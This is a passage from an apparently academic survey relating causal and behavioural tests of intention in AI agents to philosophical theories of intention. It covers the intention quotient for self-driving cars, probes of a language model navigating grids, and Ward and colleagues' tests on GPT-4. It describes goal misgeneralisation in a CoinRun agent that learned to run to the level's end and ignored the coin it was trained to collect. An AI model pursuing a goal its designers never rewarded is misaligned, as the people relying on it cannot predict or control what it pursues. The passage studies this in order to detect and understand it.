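Ward and colleagues object that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second definition identifies the wrong outcomes as intended when luck is involved. They imagine an algorithm that recommends shows and receives reward when its user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, and the algorithm receives even more reward, though it cannot make the user fall asleep.

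Suppose the user falls asleep on one evening in ten, whatever the algorithm recommends. The algorithm gets a reward of 1 if she watches, 0 if she leaves and 5 if she falls asleep. Its best policy is to recommend a show she likes, for an expected reward of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.4$. Falling asleep is the best possible outcome, so under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition the algorithm intends her to fall asleep, even though it cannot influence whether she does. The definition also implies that the algorithm does not intend her to watch while awake, although that is its reason for recommending the show.

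Ward and colleagues avoid both errors by fixing outcomes only in particular circumstances. Let $\pi$ be the policy the agent follows and $\hat\pi$ an alternative. The agent intends the outcomes in $Y$, in the circumstances $W$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\bigl[U_{Y_{\pi\mid W}}\bigr]$$

and neither $Y$ nor $W$ could be smaller. The right-hand side is the value of the alternative when the outcomes in $Y$ turn out, in circumstances $W$, as they would have under $\pi$. In the example, recommending a show she dislikes is worth only 0.5. If she were guaranteed to watch on the evenings when she is awake, it would be worth 1.4, as much as the algorithm's own policy. Adding the evenings when she is asleep changes nothing, so they drop out of $W$. The algorithm intends her to watch only when it can make a difference.

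Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed part of this problem when they observed that someone who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" rather than "intends" to win the top prize. But their definition does not distinguish hoping for an outcome a person can influence from hoping for one they cannot.

### The intention quotient

Investigators need to know an agent's utilities and beliefs to apply the causal definitions, but often they don't. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for cases such as a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. The method measures how close the car's policy was to the one most likely to cause the collision.

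Let $P_\pi(s)$ be the probability that the event happens if the agent follows its policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and let $P_{\max}(s)$ and $P_{\min}(s)$ be the highest and lowest probabilities that any allowed policy could produce. The intention quotient is

$$\rho_\pi(s) = \frac{P_\pi(s) - P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s)}.$$

The quotient is 1 if the agent does as much as it can to bring the event about and 0 if it does as much as it can to avoid it. The denominator, $\sigma(s) = P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s)$, is the scope of agency, which measures how much the agent's choices can change the event's probability. To combine several moments, investigators weight each moment's quotient by its scope of agency.

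Suppose they examine two moments before a collision.

| Moment | Lowest probability | Car's policy | Highest probability | Scope of agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Late | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The combined quotient is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2}{0.5 + 0.1} = 0.70,$$

while a plain average would be 0.50. The late attempt to avoid the pedestrian counts for little because the collision was already hard to prevent. The average scope of agency is 0.30.

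In a case study by Cano Córdoba and colleagues, a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck has blocked its view. They counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. Either finding also required an average scope of agency of at least 0.5. They excluded policies that stopped the car when nobody was near, to avoid comparing it with an unreasonably cautious driver. For the recorded accident, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope of agency was 0.18, which was not enough to decide either way.

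They then varied the road surface, the truck and the pedestrian's caution to create similar scenarios. With 21 scenarios, the quotient was 0.84 and the scope of agency 0.50, which is evidence of intention. They compared this policy with two others in the same setting. One had a quotient of 0.14, which is evidence against intention. The other stayed at 0.53 even after 100 scenarios, so the result was inconclusive.

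A car may intend something without following the best policy for it. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) gives several reasons: the car's training may have stopped early, it may be balancing several goals, or its training environment may have differed from the real one. The thresholds allow for this, and investigators can raise or lower them to match the standard of proof. None of the definitions in this section requires an agent to keep its goal over time, though the thesis includes an additional test of commitment.

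The quotient does not separate intended outcomes from side effects. If Bob burns his garage, Alice's car is certain to burn, and if he doesn't, the car is safe. His quotient and his scope of agency for destroying the car are therefore both 1, the same as for the payment. A driver who speeds because he is late could also have a high quotient for hitting pedestrians.

Changing the scenario can sometimes show whether an agent intended an outcome or caused it as a side effect. An agent that walks from cell 4 to café A, passing a dog asleep in cell 3, has a quotient of 1 for waking the dog. If the dog sleeps in cell 5 instead and the agent still goes to A, the quotient is 0. But a person has to think of the second scenario, because Cano Córdoba and colleagues' automatic methods keep only scenarios that end in the same event. The quotient is better evidence that an agent did little to avoid an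 outcome than that it acted to bring the outcome about.

### The agent that ignored the coin

Ward and colleagues have a different way to identify intended outcomes without knowing the agent's utilities. An observer intervenes in the real environment to guarantee an outcome. If the agent changes its behaviour in response, it intended that outcome. They proved that this behavioural test agrees with their original definition if the agent acts optimally under every such intervention and switches policies only when it gains by doing so.

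Researchers applied the behavioural test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. An agent was trained with reinforcement learning to collect the coin in the standard version, where it is always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was moved, the agent ran past obstacles as skilfully as before but ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. It still went to the end when the coin was placed directly in front of it, where the agent was guaranteed to get it. By the test, the agent had not intended to get the coin.

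Another agent, trained on levels with the coin in many different places, did intend to get the coin. It went to the coin wherever the coin was placed, and stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was directly in front of it.

Researchers call the first agent's error goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal that the designers did not reward. The original training could not have prevented this, because "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward while the coin was always at the end. The same could happen on the line, where an agent trained only with a café in cell 7 can earn every reward by always stepping right, and it will keep stepping right after the café moves to cell 1. A modeller therefore cannot infer an agent's goal from the reward function used to train it.

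The test is not fully conclusive, because the researchers guaranteed only one outcome. Louis intended Rufus's death, but he would still have planted his bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway. Similarly, the CoinRun agent could in principle have wanted both to get the coin and to reach the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude only that the coin was not a sufficient reason for the agent's behaviour. The agent's indifference to coins elsewhere makes it more likely that it wanted only to reach the end.

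### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Researchers now ask similar questions about language-model agents. One approach measures how well an agent's behaviour fits a proposed goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes such a measure by MacDermott and colleagues. Under this measure, a mouse in a maze is directed towards cheese to the extent that assuming it seeks cheese predicts its choices. A mouse that moves at random scores lowest, and one that always takes the single best step scores highest.

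A mouse with no sense of direction might score badly however much it wanted the cheese. Everitt and colleagues (2025) therefore first estimate what a language model can do, then compare its behaviour with the best it could achieve with those abilities. If a model can do each of two steps 90 per cent of the time when given them separately, it should finish a task that combines them about 81 per cent of the time. If it finishes only half the time, lack of ability at the separate steps doesn't explain the shortfall. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that Everitt's team found goal-directedness in this sense to be different from performance and consistent across tasks.

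Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids towards a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text. On 7-by-7 grids, 97 per cent of its moves were optimal, compared with 79 per cent on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was evidently responding to the goal's position and not to an accidental feature of the layout.

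In a further experiment, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. It succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which amounts to guaranteeing the clear path that the key was meant to provide. The model picked up the key in only 17 per cent of these runs. By the causal definitions, it had originally picked up the key mostly as a means to the goal, as the second test for a model of intention requires.

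The remaining 17 per cent need another explanation. In the grid without a door, 75 per cent of the model's non-optimal moves were towards the useless key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the key could influence its behaviour without being part of any plan to reach the goal.

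### Looking for the goal inside

An agent that takes a wrong turn may still be pursuing its goal but be mistaken about where things are, like Davidson's traveller to London, Ontario. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict what was in each square of the grid from the language model's internal activity. The better probe was right about 70 per cent of the time, with a maximum of 75.7 per cent on 11-by-11 grids. A simpler, linear probe was right 39.1 per cent of the time on those grids. The maps produced by the probes usually showed the goal and the agent close to their true positions, but showed the walls much less clearly.

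The researchers treated the decoded map as the model's belief about the grid and worked out the best moves on it. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on this map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded one. This suggests that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 57.9 per cent. With only four possible moves, the model's wrong move will sometimes look optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. Also, about 87 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid predicted its behaviour better than the decoded maps did. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several likely positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted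 for more moves than the real grid, though allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. After the reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while the accuracy of a probe for the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. Before the reasoning, a probe could predict the next five moves exactly 7.3 per cent of the time, against about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. The probe could therefore recover some information about a plan beyond the next step from the model's activity, but not much.

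To show that a representation affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Changing one layer at the positions where their probes had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. The probes detected information that correlates with the model's actions, but this experiment did not establish that the model uses the information at those positions to choose its actions.

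### Tests that find intentions too easily

Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural test may attribute intentions to any system that adapts. A thermostat switches off the heating if something else keeps the room at 20 degrees, so by this test it intended the room to be warm. They answer that the test is more appropriate for systems that more closely fit the description of a rational agent. This turns a yes-or-no question into a matter of degree, and the test sets no minimum for how close the fit must be.

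The result also depends on whether the agent is allowed to learn after the outcome is guaranteed. Colwill and Rescorla guaranteed an outcome by giving rats food whether or not they pressed the lever. A model-based agent that knows about the guarantee can change its behaviour at once, and a model-free agent will change too if it has enough time to learn that pressing no longer helps. An observer who allows this learning will attribute an intention to an agent that only stores values, so the test should use the policy the agent already has.

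Guaranteeing an outcome can also change more than the observer intended. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives, because it refused once that outcome was guaranteed. But the added sentence also named the explosive. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until then, or the mention of C-4 may have made avoiding harm outweigh being helpful.

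A control can help show which outcome a model intended. In another test, Ward and colleagues gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana at the start, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. Both changes added a fruit to the conversation, so the difference is better evidence that GPT-4 was trying to elicit the word "banana" than the first result alone. The C-4 test would need a similar control, such as a sentence that names the explosive without implying that the user knows how to make it.

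No observer can try every guarantee, because 20 possible outcomes form more than a million sets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that usually only a few outcomes matter to an agent. If no set needs more than two outcomes, 210 checks are enough. But this helps only if the observer's list includes the outcomes that matter. An observer whose list left out reaching the end of the level would not have found the first CoinRun agent's goal.

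### Whose description counts

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because each one measures only how well a system fits the observer's model of it. Some of their examples are easy to handle. If a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for finding it, so even a mouse wandering at random behaves optimally. The same is true if every path leads into a black hole. But in both cases the scope of agency is 0, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues' method yields no conclusion. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent also cannot intend an outcome that it believes it cannot affect.

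Their point about the detail of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can replace the cheese with bread to separate some of these goals, but there will always be a more detailed description she has not tested, which limits how precisely she can state the goal. Some descriptions are still better than others. The CoinRun experiments clearly ruled out "get the coin" as a full account of the first agent's goal.

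The causal definitions also depend on which events the modeller represents as separate variables. In the loop case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that the bystander intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If the model instead has a single variable for his being hit and dying, she intends his death. They suggest using the single variable when the agent cannot imagine hitting him without killing him.

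They also describe a student who studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. The grades and the job are each worth 10 to her and studying itself is worth −1, so she gets 19 if she studies. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, and she would get 20 without studying. If only the job were guaranteed, she would get 10 without studying. Guaranteeing the grades alone is therefore enough to make her stop studying, so by the definition she does not intend to get the job, although it is half of what she gains. Adding a separate variable for her sense of accomplishment corrects this, because the smallest sufficient set then contains the accomplishment and the job. Ward and colleagues' definition also requires the smallest set, so it gives the same odd result without the extra variable.

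Whether an action counts as intentional also depends on which alternatives the model lists as available. Davidson described a climber who could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought unnerves him so much that he lets go by accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that he did not let go intentionally because at that moment he had no alternative. But their mathematics doesn't determine when nerves remove an alternative, so the modeller has to decide this before applying the definition.

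Anscombe held that an action is intentional only under some of its descriptions, so whether a definition counts an action as intentional should depend partly on how the action is described. But the relevant descriptions are the agent's own. The bystander's intention depends on whether she distinguishes hitting the man from killing him, not on whether the modeller does.

Probes can read an agent's own description of its goal only if goals have a recognisable form inside a network, which Rajcic and Søgaard doubt. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is evidence that separately trained networks do not share a common code for goals, but a single network could still have a stable representation of its own goal.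 The tasks also involved only sorting points into two classes, which is very different from pursuing an outcome.

Arghal and colleagues had more success because they read the activity of one network on a task they understood. But their probe had to label every square as agent, goal, wall, open space or padding, so it could not have shown any other way the language model might have divided up the grid.

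## Comparing the models with philosophical accounts of intention

Identifying which part of a trained network, if any, is an intention requires an account of the role intentions play, which even a perfect readout of the network would not provide. Philosophers have begun to ask whether anything in reinforcement learning plays that role.

### Agents that learn and agents that act for reasons

A system might be an agent without intending anything. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) compares two neural networks to find the minimum that agency requires. AlexNet learned to label images by receiving the correct label after each training image, and its answer had no effect on which image came next. DQN learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, seeing only the screen and changes in the score. Each move affected what it saw next. To play well, it had to learn moves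 that score no points immediately but lead to places where it can score.

Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and argues that it makes DQN an agent with a goal, whereas AlexNet merely performs a function, as a heart does. The philosopher Fred Dretske had proposed a weaker condition for agency, under which a bird acts when it has learned to peck at red pellets because something in its visual system correlates with them. Butlin objects that AlexNet would then count as an agent too, since it learned to answer "panda" because something inside it correlates with pandas.

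A learner that only stores values can be an agent by Butlin's standard. Butlin (2023) adds in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems which search ahead with a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. That fits Davidson's account of reasons. But the plain agent on the line can also search ahead, and it never settles on a café, so acting for reasons doesn't require an intention in Bratman's sense. Pacherie (2026) makes a related point about method in *Agency*, arguing that starting from human intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency.

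### Five candidates

A modeller could look for the intention in the reward, the value, the policy, the option that is running, or a goal stored in the agent's state. The table applies the five tests from the opening section to each.

| Candidate | Responds to wants and beliefs | Connects means to ends | Persists | Excludes rivals | Separates aims from side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Wants only | No | No | No | Not for means |
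| Value | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only by comparing cases |
| Policy | If the agent recomputes it | Without recording why | No | One step at a time | No |
| Running option | If the agent can interrupt it | Through the manager's values | Yes | While it runs | Partly |
| Stored goal | With rules for dropping it | With values that depend on it | Yes | With a consistency check | Mostly |

Reward is closest to desire, since both cafés can be rewarding at once. It also doesn't identify the means an agent intends to use. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, Haas gives the example of making coffee. Drinking it may be rewarding in itself, while grinding the beans has value only as a step towards drinking it. The grinder's noise isn't rewarding either, so reward alone doesn't distinguish the grinding, which the coffee drinker intends, from the noise, which she merely causes.

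Whether reward is what an agent wants is itself unsettled. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) describes a tension between treating reward as a simple signal for updating what an agent has learned and treating it as what the agent aims at. He proposes that biological reward signals are evidence about a more basic value, roughly as perceptual signals are evidence about other properties, which would make reward even less like a decision.

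Value represents means better, because a cash machine becomes valuable when it leads to coffee. But cafés A and B can both have a value of 0.81, so the values don't show whether the agent has chosen one. A policy does specify a move. If it is to step left, towards A, whenever the cafés are equally good, an agent blown by the wind to a place where they are equal will head for A, whether it had been going to A or B. A policy also specifies a move for every state, whereas Bratman's traveller can decide to go to Leeds and choose a train later.

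A running option persists and excludes other options. Its weakness is that it starts as soon as the agent chooses it. Someone who decides on Wednesday to go to Leeds on Saturday still has to go to work on Thursday, which isn't part of going to Leeds. An option that began with her decision would have to include everything she did before the trip. Options therefore fit intentional action better than they fit intentions for the future.

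A stored goal is the best of the five candidates because the agent can keep it until Saturday. But storage alone is not enough, because an agent could also store a goal it has abandoned, or two goals it cannot achieve together. To function as an intention, a stored goal also needs values that connect it to means, and rules that determine when the agent drops it and which other goals the agent may adopt.

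### Choosing means and ends together

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, one of three abstracts on intention for a 2026 philosophy and psychology conference, challenges the idea that an agent settles on an end before planning how to achieve it. It defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. An agent that plans this way learns what an end is worth by simulating the steps that lead to it, so it chooses means and ends together. Deliberation also consists of running these simulations, so an intention cannot end deliberation before planning begins.

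An agent that chooses a goal before considering how to reach it can choose badly, as the agent did when it picked café A for its higher reward and overlooked the longer walk.

If the traveller considers every means, the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose she could go to any of ten cities, each with 20 trains and five hotels. Simulating every combination takes $10 \times 20 \times 5 = 1{,}000$ evaluations. If she first compares the cities using a rough estimate of how easy each is to reach, and then plans only for the best one, she needs $10 + 20 \times 5 = 110$. Her rough estimate takes means into account, but she still chooses Leeds before she chooses a train.

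*Plans, Planning, and Intention* allows for simulation at different levels of detail, such as choosing to get a drink and choosing how to move one's arm. If the agent can choose to get a drink before it simulates the arm movement, it keeps much of the order Bratman describes, in which an agent settles on an end and then works out the means. The argument succeeds against a strict separation between thinking about ends and thinking about means, but Bratman's account of partial plans does not require one.

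The claim that intentions do not end deliberation is weaker still, because a simulation has to stop before the agent can act. In *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action*, Burnston cites a finding by Bronfman and colleagues that people become less sensitive to new information once they have crossed a decision threshold. He calls this an analogue of Bratman's commitment. The finding shows that deliberation can close, but not that it stays closed until the time of a later planned action.

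The evidence for planning by simulation comes largely from two-stage tasks like Daw's. These tasks show that people use their knowledge of means, but they leave almost no time for an intention to matter. In the restaurant experiments, each trip took many steps, so people had more opportunity to stick with a choice, and most did.

### The task due before Friday

A longer delay makes the disagreement clearer. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, another of the conference abstracts, describes someone who must do a costly task before Friday. She could put it off each day from Monday to Thursday, but the longer she waits, the greater the risk that something will stop her from doing it.

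Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 to her, the effort of doing it subtracts 4, and each day's delay carries a 10 per cent risk of losing the chance for good. Doing it on Monday is worth $10 - 4 = 6$, and leaving it until Tuesday is worth $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$. An ordinary planner does the task on Monday, without needing an intention.

Temptation enters if immediate costs weigh more heavily. If today's costs count double, then on Monday doing the task is worth only $10 - 8 = 2$, while leaving it until Tuesday still seems worth 5.4, so she waits. She waits again on Tuesday and Wednesday for the same reason. She does the task on Thursday if she still can, which has probability $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. Yet on Sunday, when all the costs were in the future, she would have valued doing it on Monday at 6 and on Thursday at about 4.4.

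The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada holds that action depends on values consulted at each decision. According to the abstract, he sees a long project as a series of decisions about what to do next. Someone who spends half a day assembling furniture keeps going because the rewards stay much the same and keep favouring the next step. This works well when each step looks worthwhile as it comes up. In the example, though, putting the task off looks better every day until Thursday, and the abstract cites psychological research showing that people can plan such a task and do it early in the week. The abstract rejects three explanations of this that reinforcement learning could offer.

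On one view, choices reveal preferences, so anyone who does the task on Monday did not find it so costly. This is partly right. If the task feels like a cost of 4.5 on the day instead of 8, doing it at once is worth 5.5 and she has no temptation to resist. But if every early start proves that the cost was low, then by definition nobody can resist temptation. An experimenter could ask some people on Sunday to choose a day and tell others about the task only on Monday morning. If the people who chose in advance acted earlier but found the task just as unpleasant, choosing in advance must have made a difference. A defender of the view could reply that deciding changed their preferences, but something would still have to carry that change from Sunday to Monday.

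Another explanation is that people learn when to override their immediate impulses. Over many weeks, acting early yields an average reward of 6 and delaying yields 4.4, so an agent could learn the rule "do unpleasant tasks at once" and follow it on Monday without having decided anything on Sunday. That could explain someone who is always prompt. It is less convincing for someone who picks Tuesday for this task because she will be busy on Monday. If she instead works out on the day whether to control herself, she will still overweight the task's unpleasantness, and self-control will require additional effort.

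The last explanation uses successor representations, which store how often an agent can expect to visit each later state, with later visits counting for less. For an agent that always walks left from cell 4, the entries for cells 3, 2 and 1 are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Multiplying the entry for cell 1 by the reward at A gives the value of the trip, so if the reward doubles, the agent can find the new value without simulating the walk again. A person might similarly simulate the task in advance and join its steps into one chunk, so that she doesn't have to choose again at every step. However, she still has to start the chunk on Monday, when its cost counts as 8. If she started it on Sunday and had to finish, she would do the task on time, but the chunk would then function as an intention.

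The abstract's argument is therefore strong against models in which memory supplies only facts, past episodes and values. It does not rule out reinforcement learning in general, because a modeller can store Sunday's decision in the state like any other goal. The decision must then influence Monday's choice. If it does so through a penalty for breaking the plan, the penalty must exceed $5.4 - 2 = 3.4$.

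Some long projects are harder to fit into any of these models. Tenenbaum's *Precis of rational powers in action* describes ends that no momentary action can achieve and that leave partly open what would count as achieving them. Writing a good book is one example. No particular morning's work is decisive, and the writer may discover what would make the book good only as she writes, but a reward function has to assign numbers to outcomes she has not yet thought of.

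### Redescribing commitment as reward

If a model penalizes an agent for breaking a plan, one could object that commitment is just one more reward. The objection is hard to answer formally, because any agent that always chooses the same action in the same state can be described as maximizing a reward. The reward is 1 whenever the agent takes its usual action and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the usual action is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and any departure is worth less. If the agent's state includes its goal, this method describes every act of persistence as reward-seeking.

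But the redescription works only because the state includes the goal. A reward based on position alone cannot favor different cafés for two agents in the same cell, so the reward must also depend on each agent's stored goal. Describing commitment as a reward may remove the need for a separate kind of motive, but the agent still needs a stored goal.

The redescription is also hard to fit with the usual idea of a reward function. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that a designer or biology must set the reward function in advance, and that an agent cannot change it by learning what its actions are worth. If the function ranks cheese above grapes, an agent that knows what it is doing and makes no mistakes can only choose cheese. (He concludes that such agents are not truly morally responsible for what they do, but leaves open whether people are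 such agents.) On this account, a player who knowingly walks to the more distant restaurant must have some further reward for doing so, and that reward must be for reaching whichever restaurant she happened to choose.

In Sripada's account, people can become attached to new sources of reward. For example, someone who innately enjoys company and displays of athleticism may come to care about the Detroit Lions, an American football team. This account fits a choice of restaurant poorly, because the attachment would have to form within a few steps and vanish at the end of the round. A simpler model gives a fixed reward for reaching whatever goal is currently stored, much as Molinaro and Collins's model does. Haas describes a similar proposal by Juechems and Summerfield, in which people set themselves goals such as getting married, and reward is a by-product of computing how far they are from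 those goals.

Treating commitment as a genuine desire also has testable consequences. Suppose an agent on the line receives 0.3 each time it achieves a goal it has set itself. It could repeatedly adopt the goal of taking one step and then take it, for a total of $0.3/(1-0.9) = 3$. This total is higher than the value of walking straight to a café, so the agent would never have coffee. An agent penalised for dropping goals would have a reason to put off adopting any. Either behaviour in people would suggest that they want consistency for its own sake, since people who simply stop considering alternatives once they have decided need not behave in either way.

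*Beyond Deliberation* (2026), the third conference abstract, argues that intentions work partly as filters, so the agent tends to exclude options inconsistent with its plan before it computes their value. A gate that depends only on value could not do this, because the agent might value an excluded option highly. An agent in cell 5 with a switching penalty of 0.2 has to compute B's value of 0.9 before it can subtract the penalty and keep going to A, whereas an agent with a filter keeps going to A without considering B.

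The fishing game provides some evidence for a filter. Under a fixed penalty, a rise in the value of another catch would affect choices as much as an equal fall in the value of the current one. Holton and colleagues found instead that attractive alternatives lost more of their influence as the net filled. A fixed penalty alone does not explain this result, although people did not exclude the alternatives completely.

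Sripada (2026) has a possible reply, because *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* distinguishes value used in deciding from value used in learning, and choices among options from choices at a higher level. An agent might therefore learn to use a filter because filtering has worked well in the past, even if the filter itself does not compare values. Value would then help explain why people have commitments, but this reply would mean giving up the claim that people consult the value of the alternatives at every decision.

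The objection therefore shows that reward can describe committed behaviour, but not how the agent produces it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis among the assumptions that have shaped the field. Modellers who accept the hypothesis must still specify whether their agent stores a goal and whether the agent filters its options.

A program's stored goal stays the same until a rule changes it, but the abstract of *Beyond Deliberation* suggests that memory may gradually alter a person's intention while she is not thinking about it. Replaying past experience can change the value she attaches to a career, bad memories can make it less appealing, and the details can fade. An intention to get a particular job may become an intention to have a certain sort of career. A similar job elsewhere, which she once ruled out, then becomes acceptable,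 even though she never reconsidered her intention.

### Distal, proximal and motor intentions

Some philosophers divide intentions into levels that resemble a hierarchy of options. Pacherie distinguishes distal intentions, which are formed before the action, from proximal intentions, which start and guide it, and motor intentions, which control the detailed movements. Someone at a meeting might have a distal intention to vote for a motion, a proximal intention to raise her hand now, and a motor intention that guides her arm.

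Brozzo (2021) argues in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present* that planning and carrying out an action do not require different kinds of intention. If someone intends to raise her arm in ten minutes and keeps track of time, she will intend to raise it now once the ten minutes have passed. Her original intention has by then begun to move her to act, so a new one would add nothing.

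A stored goal can work this way if the state includes a clock. With "raise hand at minute 10" in memory, an agent following its policy keeps listening at minute 9 and raises its hand at minute 10. The modeller doesn't need to add a second goal then.

Defenders of the distinction can reply that an intention for the present is more detailed. Brozzo answers that the earlier intention doesn't expire when the action begins. A swimmer who decided on Monday to cross the English Channel must still intend to cross it when she is halfway over, or she would get into the boat. Her more detailed intention to swim breaststroke also helps her plan, since it leads her to move her arms in a certain way and she can reconsider it if she tires. Because both intentions help her plan and guide her action, Brozzo proposes a hierarchy of intentions that are all of one kind.

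Options are organised in much the same way. "Cross the Channel" and "swim breaststroke" would both be options, differing only in duration and level of detail. Options are therefore a natural formal counterpart to Brozzo's theory, though this is not evidence that human intentions have this structure.

A hierarchy also captures a distinction Brozzo draws between two concert-goers who both intend to arrive by horse-drawn carriage. One intends to go to the concert and has chosen the carriage as her means, while the other intends to go by carriage or not at all. They behave identically as long as the carriage arrives. If it breaks down, a manager with the goal "be at the concert" can choose the bus, but an agent whose only goal is "be at the concert by carriage" can no longer achieve it.

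The lowest level may need separate treatment, because controlling muscles seems to require a different kind of representation. An intention to grasp an ice cream doesn't specify an angle for the wrist. Philosophers call this the interface problem, and Burnston thinks no proposed solution succeeds, because many movements would satisfy the same intention and its content can't select one. A goal-conditioned worker avoids part of this difficulty. Its policy, $\pi_L(a \mid s, g)$, chooses a movement based on both the goal and the current state, so the positions of the hand and the ice cream can supply what the goal leaves out. The designer still has to put the goal in a form the worker can use, and learning to do that for goals in ordinary language is a substantial part of the original problem.

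### Several mechanisms under one name

Burnston's own solution is to reject the assumption that creates the interface problem, namely that a reasoning system makes a decision and passes it to the motor system. He argues that possible actions compete within the systems for perception and movement until one crosses a threshold. In some experiments, people have to start reaching before they know which of several targets is correct. Their hands first head for a point between the targets, so they seem to prepare several movements at once. In monkeys, neurons in an area that prepares movements also encode two possible actions before a cue shows which is correct.

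Thoughts expressed in words, such as "pet the dog", affect this competition but don't determine its result, because they leave too much about the movement unspecified. Burnston thinks the competition can extend to planning if people also imagine distant outcomes and represent sequences of actions. Someone choosing breakfast might picture oatmeal and eggs, and the more attractive image would trigger the steps towards the pantry or the refrigerator.

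Burnston therefore argues that "intention" doesn't refer to a single kind of mental state. It may refer to an imagined outcome, a verbal resolution or the winner of a competition between movements, and none of these has every property that philosophers ascribe to intentions. He still wants causal explanations, but he thinks anyone who explains an action by an intention should say which state they mean and what it did.

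The five candidates in reinforcement learning fit this pluralism fairly well. Values connect means to ends, a running option sustains present action, and a stored goal preserves a decision for later. If a modeller calls all of them intentions, claims about different things will seem to conflict. For example, *Plans, Planning, and Intention* is mainly about how an agent evaluates possible actions, while *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* is about what the agent keeps afterwards.

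Pluralism doesn't refute Bratman's account, which describes intentions by their role in planning. Several parts working together could fill that role even if none could alone. For example, a stored goal, a filter and a set of goal-dependent values might together make an agent settle on what to do, plan and persist, even if they were spread across a network or a brain. Burnston's argument is stronger against the theory that an intention is a sentence-like state formed in one system and sent to another.

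### Knowing what one is doing

Bratman's tests leave out what mattered most to Anscombe about intentional action, which is that people know what they are doing without observing themselves. A goal-conditioned agent partly has this feature. Its policy receives the goal directly, so it doesn't have to infer the goal from its own movements, as the cooks in Bayesian Delegation do.

Such an agent can also respond to failure in the two ways that Anscombe contrasted with her shopper and detective. Suppose an agent heading for A steps left from cell 3, expecting to reach cell 2, but a gust of wind puts it in cell 4. It may correct its prediction, like the detective, by lowering its estimate of the chance that a left step succeeds, for instance from 1 to 0.9. It also corrects the outcome, like the shopper, by keeping A as its goal and stepping left again. Brozzo notes that desires set a standard for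 the world too, so correcting the outcome does not show that the stored goal is an intention.

An agent can also know its goal without knowing what it is doing. The man at Anscombe's pump is replenishing the water supply only if water is reaching the house. If the pipe has burst, he still has the goal but is no longer doing what he thinks he is doing. An agent would need to combine its goal with an accurate model of its situation to know that it is on its way to A. This standard would still exclude Davidson's carbon copier, who doubts that he is succeeding.

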